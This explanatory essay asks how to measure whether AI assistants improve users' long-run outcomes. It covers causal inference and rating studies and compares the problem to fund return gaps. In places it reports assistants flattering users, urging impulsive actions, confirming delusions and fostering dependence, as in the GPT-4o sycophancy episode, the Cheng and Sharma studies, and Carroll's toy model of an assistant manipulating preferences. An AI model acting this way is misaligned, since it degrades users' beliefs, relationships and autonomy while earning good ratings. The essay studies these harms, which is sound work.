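# Measuring whether AI assistants improve users' long-run outcomes

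## What does it mean for an assistant to improve a user's long-run outcomes?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are conversational programs that run on large language models. People use them for schoolwork, medical questions, money, career decisions and personal troubles. An assistant improves a user's long-run outcomes if the user's life goes better, months or years later, than it would have without the assistant. The companies that make assistants see very little of this. They see the conversation, a rating if the user leaves one, and whether the user comes back.

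A student with a mathematics exam in three months pastes her homework into an assistant most evenings, gets the answers and presses thumbs up. She then sits the exam without the assistant. Her thumbs up records *satisfaction*, the user's rating of an interaction at or just after its end. Her regular use is *engagement*, which covers how often, how long and how persistently a person uses an assistant. Her exam mark is an *outcome*, something that happens in the user's life after using an assistant, measured at a stated later date. Satisfaction and engagement can be high while the outcome is poor. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments on arithmetic and reading comprehension in which people did better while they had AI help, but after losing it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

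Developers know that the distinction matters. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It had recently withdrawn an update that made its model too agreeable, and said it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. But return visits measure engagement, so the student would count as a success even if her marks were poor.

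### The quantity to measure

Suppose she scores 61. To tell whether the assistant helped, we need to compare that score with the one she would have got otherwise. What would have happened to the same user without the assistant, or with a different version of it, is called the *counterfactual*. If Y(1) is a user's outcome at the stated date with the assistant, and Y(0) is the same user's outcome at that date without it, then the assistant's effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0).

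Nobody can observe the same student's term both with and without the assistant. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his example, a fourth grader takes either a new year-long arithmetic programme or the standard one, so the test at the end of the year gives only one of the two possible scores. Holland contrasts this with a light switch. Someone who flicks the switch off and on can reasonably claim to have seen both results, assuming the room is the same each time. But a student who spends one term with the assistant and the next without it carries into the second term whatever she learned, or failed to learn, in the first.

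The way round the problem is to give up on the individual and ask about the average over a population of users:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E stands for the average. The right-hand side contains two separate averages, so we can estimate one from people who use the assistant and the other from people who don't. However, the result describes the population and may be wrong for any one student.

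"Without the assistant" also needs a definition because, as Holland stresses, a cause has an effect only relative to another cause. The alternative might be a textbook, a search engine, a human tutor or no help at all. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs Y(0) to be the outcome with the old model, while a school deciding whether to allow assistants needs it to be the outcome when students do homework without one. The choice can change the sign of the effect, since a new model that explains before it answers could leave students better off than the old model would but worse off than a textbook would.

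### Selection, confounding and random assignment

Comparing people who use the assistant with people who don't can give a badly misleading estimate of its effect. The example below illustrates this with invented marks for four students. It includes both potential marks for each student, which no real dataset could do.

| Student | Mark with assistant | Mark without | Effect | Chooses to use it? |
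|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 82 | −4 | Yes |
| 2 | 72 | 76 | −4 | Yes |
| 3 | 56 | 60 | −4 | No |
| 4 | 50 | 54 | −4 | No |

Using the assistant lowers every student's mark by 4 points. An analyst who saw only the real marks would instead credit it with a gain of 18 points, because the two users average 75 and the two non-users average 57. This observed difference is the sum of the effect on users (−4) and the difference that would have existed if nobody had used the assistant (79 − 57 = 22).

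The second part comes from *selection*, which means that people who take up the assistant already differ from those who don't. Selection biases the comparison when whatever leads people to use the assistant also affects the outcome. For example, keen students may be quicker to try new study tools and also do better in exams. Such a shared cause produces *confounding*, because the comparison mixes its effect with the assistant's. In an example from the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), physically fit people are more likely to be active firefighters and less likely to die early, so a simple comparison makes the job look safer than it is. Confounding can also make a drug such as aspirin look worse than it is, because doctors tend to prescribe it to people with heart disease, who already have a higher risk of stroke. Assistants plausibly attract both keen students and failing ones, so an analyst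 can't assume the direction of the bias.

A user's life can improve while they use an assistant without the assistant causing the improvement. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) reports that users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, improved over four weeks in life satisfaction, sleep quality and other respects, and that those who used it more regularly tended to improve more. The paper suggests that encouraging regular use may be beneficial, but there are other possible explanations for these results. People often look for help when they feel at their worst, and some of them would have recovered in four weeks anyway. Feeling better may also make it easier to keep up a routine, so the improvement may have caused the regular use. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe the same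 ambiguity for harm. If a user grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both.

*Random assignment* removes the problem because chance alone determines who gets the assistant. Chance is unrelated to motivation or prior ability, so the two groups differ at the start only by luck. Those differences can still distort the estimate when the groups are small. There are six ways to pick two of the four students above, and the resulting estimates range from −26 to +18. Their average is exactly −4, the true effect, and estimates cluster more tightly around the true effect as the groups grow. Without random assignment, an analyst can try to adjust for the shared causes, for example by comparing keen users only with keen non-users. This works if the analyst has measured enough of those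 causes to account for all the confounding, but a developer's usage logs are unlikely to include how much a student cares about mathematics.

### Which outcome?

Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but researchers still have to choose the outcome, Y. They could use an external record such as a grade, a payslip or a diagnosis, which doesn't depend on the user's mood or gratitude towards the assistant. But these records are narrow, and sometimes they move in a misleading direction. An assistant that persuades people to see a doctor about a worrying symptom will raise the number of diagnoses, which can look like worse health. If someone leaves a well-paid job they hate, earnings data will show only a loss.

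Well-being questionnaires cover more of life. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the WHO-5, which has five statements, including "I have felt calm and relaxed" and "I woke up feeling fresh and rested". Respondents say how often each has been true over the last two weeks, from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). The scorer adds up the answers and multiplies the total by four to get a score from 0 to 100 (WHO, 2024). A score below 50 is the suggested sign of poor well-being and a reason for further assessment.

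The scale has tested well. *Psychometric evaluation and updated community norms of the WHO-5 well-being index* (2025) reports answers from a representative sample of 2,515 people in Germany. Answers to the five items were highly consistent (a reliability of 0.95, where 1 is perfect), and people who were more depressed or lonely had lower scores, with correlations of −0.64 for depression and −0.54 for loneliness. Scores were comparable across men and women and across age groups, but earlier studies have reached different conclusions about whether they are comparable across cultures, which is a problem for a product with users in most countries.

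The spread of scores is a bigger practical obstacle. The German average was about 68 out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 23. If an assistant raised well-being by 2 points, a trial with one measurement per person would, by the usual formula, need roughly 2,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. The WHO-5 also covers only the last two weeks, so a student's score during exams will mostly reflect the exams.

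The remaining candidate is the user's own later judgement. Months afterwards, a developer could ask the student whether she is glad or regrets that she used the assistant as she did. Her answer would reflect her own view of what matters, and it can include consequences that no record or questionnaire covers. But she would have to estimate what would have happened if she hadn't used the assistant that way, which she has never seen. She may blame the assistant when the exam paper was hard, or credit it when the paper was easy. Hindsight feedback, a rating that users give once they know what followed, is therefore better than a thumbs up given that night only because the user knows more.

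### Whose judgement counts

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the most direct proposal for acting on long-run outcomes. They argue that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being. Current models are trained largely on human judgements of which of two responses is better. The paper accepts that this works for coding or summarising, where people can judge success at once, but focuses on personal advice, where the answer a user wants to hear often differs from the one that serves them. It calls on every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users would choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly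 justify any pushback, and the user could overrule it. To find out whether the mode works, providers would send opt-in follow-ups days or weeks later, and studies would use established questionnaires alongside outcomes specific to the user's decision.

Anderson and colleagues address the objection that optimising for well-being builds contested values into a product and invites paternalism. They propose choice, reversibility and transparency as safeguards, but concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Letting users choose protects them but makes evaluation harder, because people who pick the coach probably already want to change something. Comparing coach users with everyone else would therefore have the same flaw as the table above.

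Opting in also doesn't settle which standard applies. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers who optimise for the long term must state openly whose welfare they are pursuing, over what horizon and by which values. The student's parents might choose the exam mark. Her school might care whether she can still do the mathematics a year later, and she might care most about having her evenings free. A developer that reports a single number has chosen between their priorities, even if unintentionally.

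A harder problem is that an assistant may change the preferences by which people judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. If the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it could learn to soothe her worries about health, because that may satisfy her more than nagging her about vegetables. Alice would end up content with her diet and with the assistant, but she would have been appalled by this outcome when she made her first request.

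Carroll and colleagues' formal model lets the score for each step depend on the person's preferences at some moment, but it is hard to choose which moment. In a toy example, an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first push at −100, but once converted he scores each later one at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is always to convert him. Scoring every step by his initial preferences avoids this, but if Bob started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would favour keeping him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such scoring rules and found that each either rewarded influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be practical, favouring no action at all in many settings.

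Other work solves part of the problem. An assistant could be judged by what the user would want if better informed, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this deals with mistaken beliefs and not with a genuine change of values. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates permissible preference change from manipulation. Any account of teaching needs this distinction, since good teachers change what their students want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. Choosing the baseline for judging that shift is another form of choosing Y(0), and the choice depends on the setting. Sometimes the baseline is minimal intervention, but in education it might be the influence of a human tutor.

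Researchers should record users' aims before the assistant can alter them. They can then compare later results with both the original aims and the users' current views. Random assignment also lets them detect whether the assistant changed people's aims, though statistics can't show whether the change was good.

### Why outcomes are hard to observe

A developer that has settled these questions still has to wait for results. The student's mark arrives three months after the first conversation, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. The mark also reflects about a hundred evenings of use, so it doesn't show which answers helped and which did harm. Teachers, friends, illnesses and perhaps a second assistant affect the mark too. Random assignment stops these other causes from biasing the average, but they still add noise, which pushes the required number of participants into the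 thousands.

Most of the outcomes that matter also happen outside the chat window. A developer that wanted exam marks would have to ask students for them or link user accounts to school records. Diaries and panel studies can follow people over time, but Denton and colleagues note that they are hard to run at scale, and the people who keep answering may differ from those who stop. Closer tracking means collecting sensitive information about people's health, money and relationships. Li and colleagues warn that a safety measure of this kind can create a privacy risk while addressing another risk, and call for consent, minimal data collection and limited retention.

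Finally, users want different things. Supplying the answer may be bad for a student who has to learn the method but right for someone who only wants a tax form finished. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) draws on research that separates practical, entertainment, social and escapist motives, and suggests that the long-term implications of AI use may depend on why people use it as well as how often. A single average can hide these differences. In an invented example in *Causal Inference*, a heart transplant raises the risk of death for women and lowers it equally for men, so the average effect is zero even though the operation affects both groups.

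Finance is a useful comparison because investors' accounts record every deposit and withdrawal, and every result is measured in money. Finance researchers have also argued for decades over one measure of investors' outcomes, the gap between the return a fund reports and the return its investors' money earned.

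## How far do satisfaction and engagement depart from outcomes?

Ratings and return visits probably track outcomes for some uses of an assistant. If they always did, developers would hardly need to measure outcomes. The best evidence that they can diverge from outcomes comes from a university and predates AI assistants.

### Ratings of professors and later marks

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended the United States Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses, so the keenest students can't choose the best teachers. All introductory calculus students follow the same syllabus and sit the same exam. The professors divide the marking by question, so a generous marker can't favour their own class. Students must then take further mathematics and engineering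 courses, regardless of how good their calculus professor was. For each calculus professor, Carrell and West could therefore compare the ratings students gave with the students' marks in calculus and in later courses.

Professors with better ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) but worse in later courses (−0.31). One professor ranked sixth for ratings and seventh for students' calculus marks, but last for their marks in later courses.

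Carrell and West divide a professor's effect on later marks into two parts:

λ₂ = ρλ₁ + φ

Here λ₁ is the professor's effect on calculus marks, and λ₂ is the effect on the same students' later marks. ρ is the share of the calculus effect that carries over, and φ is anything useful the professor taught that the calculus exam did not test. Carrell and West estimated ρ at −0.14, which was not clearly different from zero. They found no sign that the advantage students could see when they rated the professor lasted into later courses. Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught to it while others taught more broadly, but Carrell and West say they can only speculate about the cause.

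The effects were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average at preparing students for later courses raised their later marks by about 5% of a standard deviation. The correlations above cover only calculus, and across all subjects Carrell and West say only that ratings predict later marks poorly. Still, they measured a later outcome for students randomly assigned to professors, and many American universities use such ratings to decide whom to promote.

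### Agreeable assistants

An assistant can also earn good ratings by giving users something they enjoy immediately, such as agreement. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

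Users' ratings contributed to this. During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this addition, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Ratings then misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model while others kept the old one. Such tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they cover both satisfaction and engagement. The results were good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

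OpenAI published no figures on what happened to people who followed the model's advice, so nobody can say how much harm it did. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who eventually notice a problem, but it may not help with those who enjoy being flattered for years.

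*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how sycophancy affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two randomly assigned versions of GPT-4o. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

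| Participant's answer | Difference with the sycophantic version |
|---|---|
| I was in the right | +1.03 |
| I am willing to apologise or make amends | −0.49 |
| The responses were good | +0.46 |
| I would use this assistant again | +0.61 |

People therefore preferred the version that made them less willing to repair the relationship. The other two experiments used written dilemmas in which Reddit users had judged one person to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person, read a single reply and wrote a message to the other party. Among those who read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a sycophantic one. In one of these experiments, Cheng and colleagues told half the participants that a human had written the reply. Those participants rated the same text more highly than the others did, but there was no detectable difference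 in how much sycophancy swayed the two groups.

Random assignment means that the two versions caused these differences. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended just after the conversation, not whether they apologised or kept their friends. They did not follow participants over time, as was done in a four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI. They also had no neutral version for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical version making people feel guilty. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault. Some people who got the critical version may have done nothing wrong, and an apology would not have been a better outcome for them.

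Commercial assistants were often this agreeable at the time. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

### Conversations that could mislead users

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in everyday use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these results.

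A small language model first removed conversations where distortion was hardly relevant, such as most coding help. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then used written criteria to rate the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counted as mild and confirming a delusion counted as severe. If the potential was moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the user had been affected, such as an expression of regret or an action based on a false belief. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

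Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports these approximate frequencies:

| What may be distorted | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that everyday events prove a conspiracy against the user | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions, in several areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

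Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also depends on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

These figures are rough. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, where a one-level error can turn a mild case into a moderate one. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

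In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. This was true of all three kinds of distortion. It may be because people like being told they are right. Conversations in which the assistant failed at its task may also have lowered the average, although the pattern was similar across subject areas. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

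Ratings were different when users appeared to have acted on the advice. Some had sent a message Claude drafted, often to a partner or relative, and then written things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements got a thumbs up much less often than average. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, and most kept believing it.

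The low ratings are weak evidence that users rate advice accurately once they know the consequences, because the ratings partly reflect how the researchers found these cases. The model often identified the affected users by their regret, and someone who has just written that they should have trusted their own intuition is likely to press thumbs down. A user who regretted a message and never came back would not appear among these cases. The false beliefs are more informative, because they suggest that time and experience don't correct a rating when the user misreads what happened.

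Sharma and colleagues also examined whether training would reward such conversations. Developers often train assistants with a *preference model*, which predicts which of several responses people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and let one of Anthropic's preference models choose among them. Its choices did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. That is better than the thumbs data would suggest, but the preference model still did little to discourage them. Other researchers who trained models on immediate ratings reported that users' utility fell.

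### Why potential for harm is not an outcome

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference between potential and actual harm with a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, but the patient may be far better off for the visit. Similarly, if a user sends her sister an apology that Claude wrote, it might end a long quarrel or start a new one, and the conversation would get the same rating for disempowerment potential in both cases.

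To measure the outcome, the researchers needed to know what later happened between the sisters. To measure Claude's effect, they also needed to know what would have happened without Claude. They knew neither because they examined each conversation in isolation. They found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations and their actions in 0.018%, but these figures also depend on what users happened to write in the same conversation. The true rates are probably higher, since many people would not return to tell an assistant that its advice went badly.

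The study also gives a reason to distrust engagement as a measure of outcomes. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe dependence on Claude. In some of these, users asked Claude to decide things as basic as whether to shower or eat first, and the conversations could run to hundreds of messages. These users would rank among the product's most successful by most measures of engagement. Conversations with more dependence were also more likely to have disempowerment potential, though the study doesn't establish whether one caused the other.

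### Believed and measured speed

People can misjudge a benefit even when flattery and emotion have little to do with it. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one.

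Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had recorded the times themselves for each task without noticing the slowdown. They finished every task, and the average one took only two hours, but they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

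The trial measured an immediate outcome, and it asked programmers how much time they had saved, not how satisfied they were. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models, since these programmers had years of experience with large projects that hold code to high standards.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger because some programmers and tasks were missing from the trial. More programmers than before refused to take part because they would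 have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people too.

Strong engagement can therefore make an assistant's effect harder to measure, because the people and tasks that might benefit most are the first to drop out of the comparison. Programmers' refusals to work without AI are also weak evidence of its benefit. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. An Uber is both faster and more comfortable than walking, and a programmer could refuse to give up AI for either reason.

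Even an accurate estimate of speed can exaggerate the benefit. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR suggests that AI leads people to take on tasks that weren't worth doing before. For instance, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, though the project hardly needed one. Some respondents also seem to have overestimated the value. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

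### When satisfaction is a good guide

When OpenAI explained the GPT-4o episode, it defended thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Users notice many failures immediately. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether the total is right. If it is, and the total was all they needed, the outcome has already happened by the time they rate the answer. Carrell and West's students were in a similar position with their current course, and their ratings did reflect how well they were learning to pass its exam.

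A thumbs up is harder to interpret, because the user may not have found the problem yet. Satisfaction can track outcomes only if the user sees the result that matters before rating it and can tell whether it is good. Judging a spreadsheet total is easy, but judging a legal letter or a diagnosis is much harder. For the rating to show that the assistant helped, the user also needs a realistic idea of how they would have managed without it, which METR's programmers lacked even though they could check their code.

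The immediate benefit must also carry over to later ones. In Carrell and West's terms, ρ should be large, and φ, the part of the benefit that nobody can see yet, should differ little between the assistants being compared. The mathematics student's thumbs up may accurately reflect how much the assistant helped with tonight's homework, but an assistant that made her work through the method might get a lower rating and still improve her exam mark more, because most of its benefit would be in φ.

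These conditions can hold at first and then fail. An assistant can change the standard by which users judge it, as may have happened to the people who came to believe in conspiracies. Ratings can also stop tracking quality once a developer rewards a model for high ones, because the model may learn to get them by agreeing with users. A developer that trains on thumbs data therefore needs another measure to check whether the ratings still track quality.

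Return visits are informative under similar conditions, and only if people would leave when the assistant stopped helping. Someone who compares two assistants' code every day will probably drop the worse one, but someone who feels unable to decide anything alone may keep using an assistant even if it isn't helping. In education, better outcomes can even reduce return visits, since a student who has understood algebra has less reason to ask about it again.

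## How is the gap between fund returns and investor returns calculated?

A mutual fund pools money from many investors to buy shares, bonds or other assets. The fund publishes its return, but investors can add or withdraw money along the way, so their own returns also depend on how much they held during its good and bad periods. Two American research companies, Morningstar and DALBAR, publish yearly estimates of this gap. Both have found that investors usually earn less than the published return, but DALBAR's long-run estimates have been several times larger than Morningstar's.

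### Two returns from the same fund

The *time-weighted return* is the return on one sum held in a fund from the start to the end of a period, ignoring later deposits and withdrawals. If the fund returns r₁ in the first year, r₂ in the second and so on for n years, the time-weighted return per year is

[(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) … (1 + rₙ)]^(1/n) − 1

The *dollar-weighted return* is the internal rate of return on all money put in and taken out. This is the constant yearly rate, d, that would turn the investor's actual deposits and withdrawals into the sum she ended up with:

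V₀(1 + d)^n + C₁(1 + d)^(n−1) + … + Cₙ₋₁(1 + d) = Vₙ

V₀ is the opening sum, Vₙ is the final value, and C₁ is the money she adds at the end of year one (negative if she withdraws). Years when she has more money invested count more toward the dollar-weighted return. The *return gap* is the dollar-weighted return minus the time-weighted return, so a negative gap means the average dollar earned less than the fund reported.

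Suppose a fund gains 50% in its first year and loses 20% in its second. A sum left alone for both years grows by a factor of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The square root of 1.2 is 1.095, so the time-weighted return is 9.5% a year. An investor puts in 100 at the start, has 150 a year later and adds another 100. The 20% loss then reduces her 250 to 200. She has paid in 200 and ends with 200, so her dollar-weighted return is 0% and the gap is −9.5 percentage points.

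Both returns are correct. The fund made 20% for anyone who stayed for two years, but this investor had most of her money in it during the bad year. If the fund had lost 20% first and then gained 50%, its time-weighted return would still be 9.5%, but her two deposits would have grown to 270. Her dollar-weighted return would then be 21.8% and the gap would be +12.2 points, even though she had done the same thing. If the fund earned the same return every year, the gap would be zero whatever she did.

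Fund managers prefer the time-weighted return because they don't control when clients add or withdraw money. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, requires it for most portfolios under its reporting standards. The time-weighted return is a fair way to judge a manager, but it doesn't measure how much money the clients made.

### How Morningstar calculates the gap

Morningstar's latest estimate comes from Ptak (2026), in *Mind the Gap 2026*, and covers the ten years from the start of 2016 to the end of 2025. The calculation has five steps:

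1. Ptak starts with the US mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs, which trade on a stock exchange like shares) that existed on 1 January 2016. There were 22,859 of them, and they held about $13.6 trillion.
2. For each fund, Morningstar estimates how much money investors added or withdrew each month.
3. Ptak adds the funds' assets and monthly flows together, as if they were one enormous fund.
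4. He finds the constant monthly rate of return that would turn the opening assets and all the later flows into the assets held at the end. This gives the dollar-weighted return, which Morningstar calls the "investor return".
5. For comparison, he takes each fund's opening assets, compounds them at that fund's own monthly returns until the end of 2025, and adds up the results. This gives the "total return", which is what the money would have earned if nobody had moved it.

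Morningstar estimates the flows in the second step by working backwards from each fund's size. If a fund begins a month with $100 million, returns 2% and ends with $105 million, investors must have added about $3 million. According to Morningstar's *Estimated Net Cash Flow Methodology* (2018), the formula also adds back dividends that investors took in cash, which would otherwise look like withdrawals.

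Many funds closed during the decade. Ptak includes them because funds that do badly are more likely to close, so leaving them out would make the results look too good. If a fund shut down and returned its investors' money, he treats that money as cash earning nothing until the end of 2025. If it merged with another fund, he treats its assets as a transfer to that fund.

The calculation leaves out funds launched after 2015, so someone who sold an older fund and bought one of these appears only to have withdrawn money. It also excludes commodity funds. The overall figure excludes funds that invest in other funds, because including them would count the same dollars twice.

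### What Morningstar found

The average dollar earned 8.7% a year, while the funds returned 9.9%. The gap of −1.2 points is about 12% of the funds' return. Morningstar's estimates for the four previous ten-year periods ranged from −1.1 to −1.7 points.

| Type of fund | Investor return | Total return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | 12.8% | 13.3% | −0.4 |
| Shares in one sector | 9.4% | 10.6% | −1.2 |
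| International shares | 7.8% | 8.9% | −1.1 |
| Allocation (a mix, usually shares and bonds) | 7.8% | 8.4% | −0.7 |
| Alternative strategies | 2.6% | 4.1% | −1.6 |
| Taxable bonds | 1.9% | 3.0% | −1.0 |
| Municipal bonds | 1.1% | 2.2% | −1.1 |
| All funds | 8.7% | 9.9% | −1.2 |

(Returns are per year and gaps are in percentage points. Some gaps differ slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.)

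The overall gap is wider than the gap for most individual fund types, probably because pooling all the funds also captures money moving between types. Over the decade, investors withdrew about $1.55 trillion from US share funds, which returned 13.3% a year, and added about $1.45 trillion to taxable bond funds, which returned 3.0%. That lowered the return on the average dollar, but it may have been sensible, since someone who wants to keep 60% of her savings in shares has to sell some whenever they rise faster than her bonds.

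Investors can earn more even when the gap is wider. The average dollar in ETFs trailed the funds by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for ordinary mutual funds, but it earned more (9.5% a year against 8.5%). Investors in municipal bond funds received only half of their funds' return, but the gap was just 1.1 points because the funds returned so little.

Fees made little difference to the gap, which was −1.0 points for the cheapest fifth of funds and −1.2 for the most expensive. The pattern was clearer for volatility, with gaps of −0.4 points for the steadiest fifth and −2.1 for the most volatile. Ptak suggests that sharp price movements tempt people to trade at bad moments. Volatility can also affect the gap when investors aren't reacting to prices, because a deposit alters the gap only if returns before and after it differ. In a volatile fund, even a routine deposit can move the gap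 a long way in either direction.

How people hold a fund may also affect the gap. Morningstar (2026) notes that many people own allocation funds through retirement plans, which automatically invest part of each paycheck. These funds also adjust their own mix of assets, so their owners have less reason to trade.

### Bitcoin funds and other extreme cases

The gap was much larger for a group of ETFs that hold bitcoin and began trading in January 2024. By the end of 2025, the average dollar in them had gained about 22% a year, nearly 14 percentage points less than the funds had returned. Bitcoin's price then fell. By 30 June 2026, the funds' return since launch was still 8.5% a year, but the average dollar had lost 5.8% a year.

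Most of the new money arrived after bitcoin had risen sharply, in early 2024 and again in the first half of 2025, and investors withdrew money during the later fall. The funds' returns therefore showed a modest gain, while their investors as a group lost money. The funds were also new, so much of their money could only arrive after the starting date. The 8.5% figure is the return for someone who bought on the first day.

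The gap between fund returns and investor returns can be even larger in a single fund. One ETF, which offers twice the daily movement of shares in Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, returned 47.6% a year over three years, but the average dollar invested in it lost more than 38% a year. In a similar ETF for shares in Google's parent company, the average dollar returned almost 24 percentage points more than the fund.

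Investors also did better than their funds in "buffer" ETFs, which use financial contracts to keep returns within a set range for a fixed term. People tended to buy these in the month when a new term began. In 2022, many bought in July, after most of that year's losses. Ptak describes this timing as fortunate, and bad luck could similarly produce a negative gap.

### What Morningstar says the gap does not show

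Ptak warns against treating the gap as proof that ordinary investors are foolish. People who invest part of every pay cheque, or who regularly rebalance their shares and bonds, can end up with a gap too. He also says the gap is not a literal loss, because someone who could not buy a fund until after it had risen never had the earlier gains.

The investor return is also an average over dollars rather than people. If one investor has $1 million in a fund and 99 others have $1,000 each, the first holds about 91% of the money. Even if the other 99 all matched the fund's return, the investor return could fall well short of it.

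The market as a whole can have no gap, because every purchase is also somebody else's sale. The study covers only part of the market, so its investors can fall behind if others get ahead, but Ptak does not identify those others.

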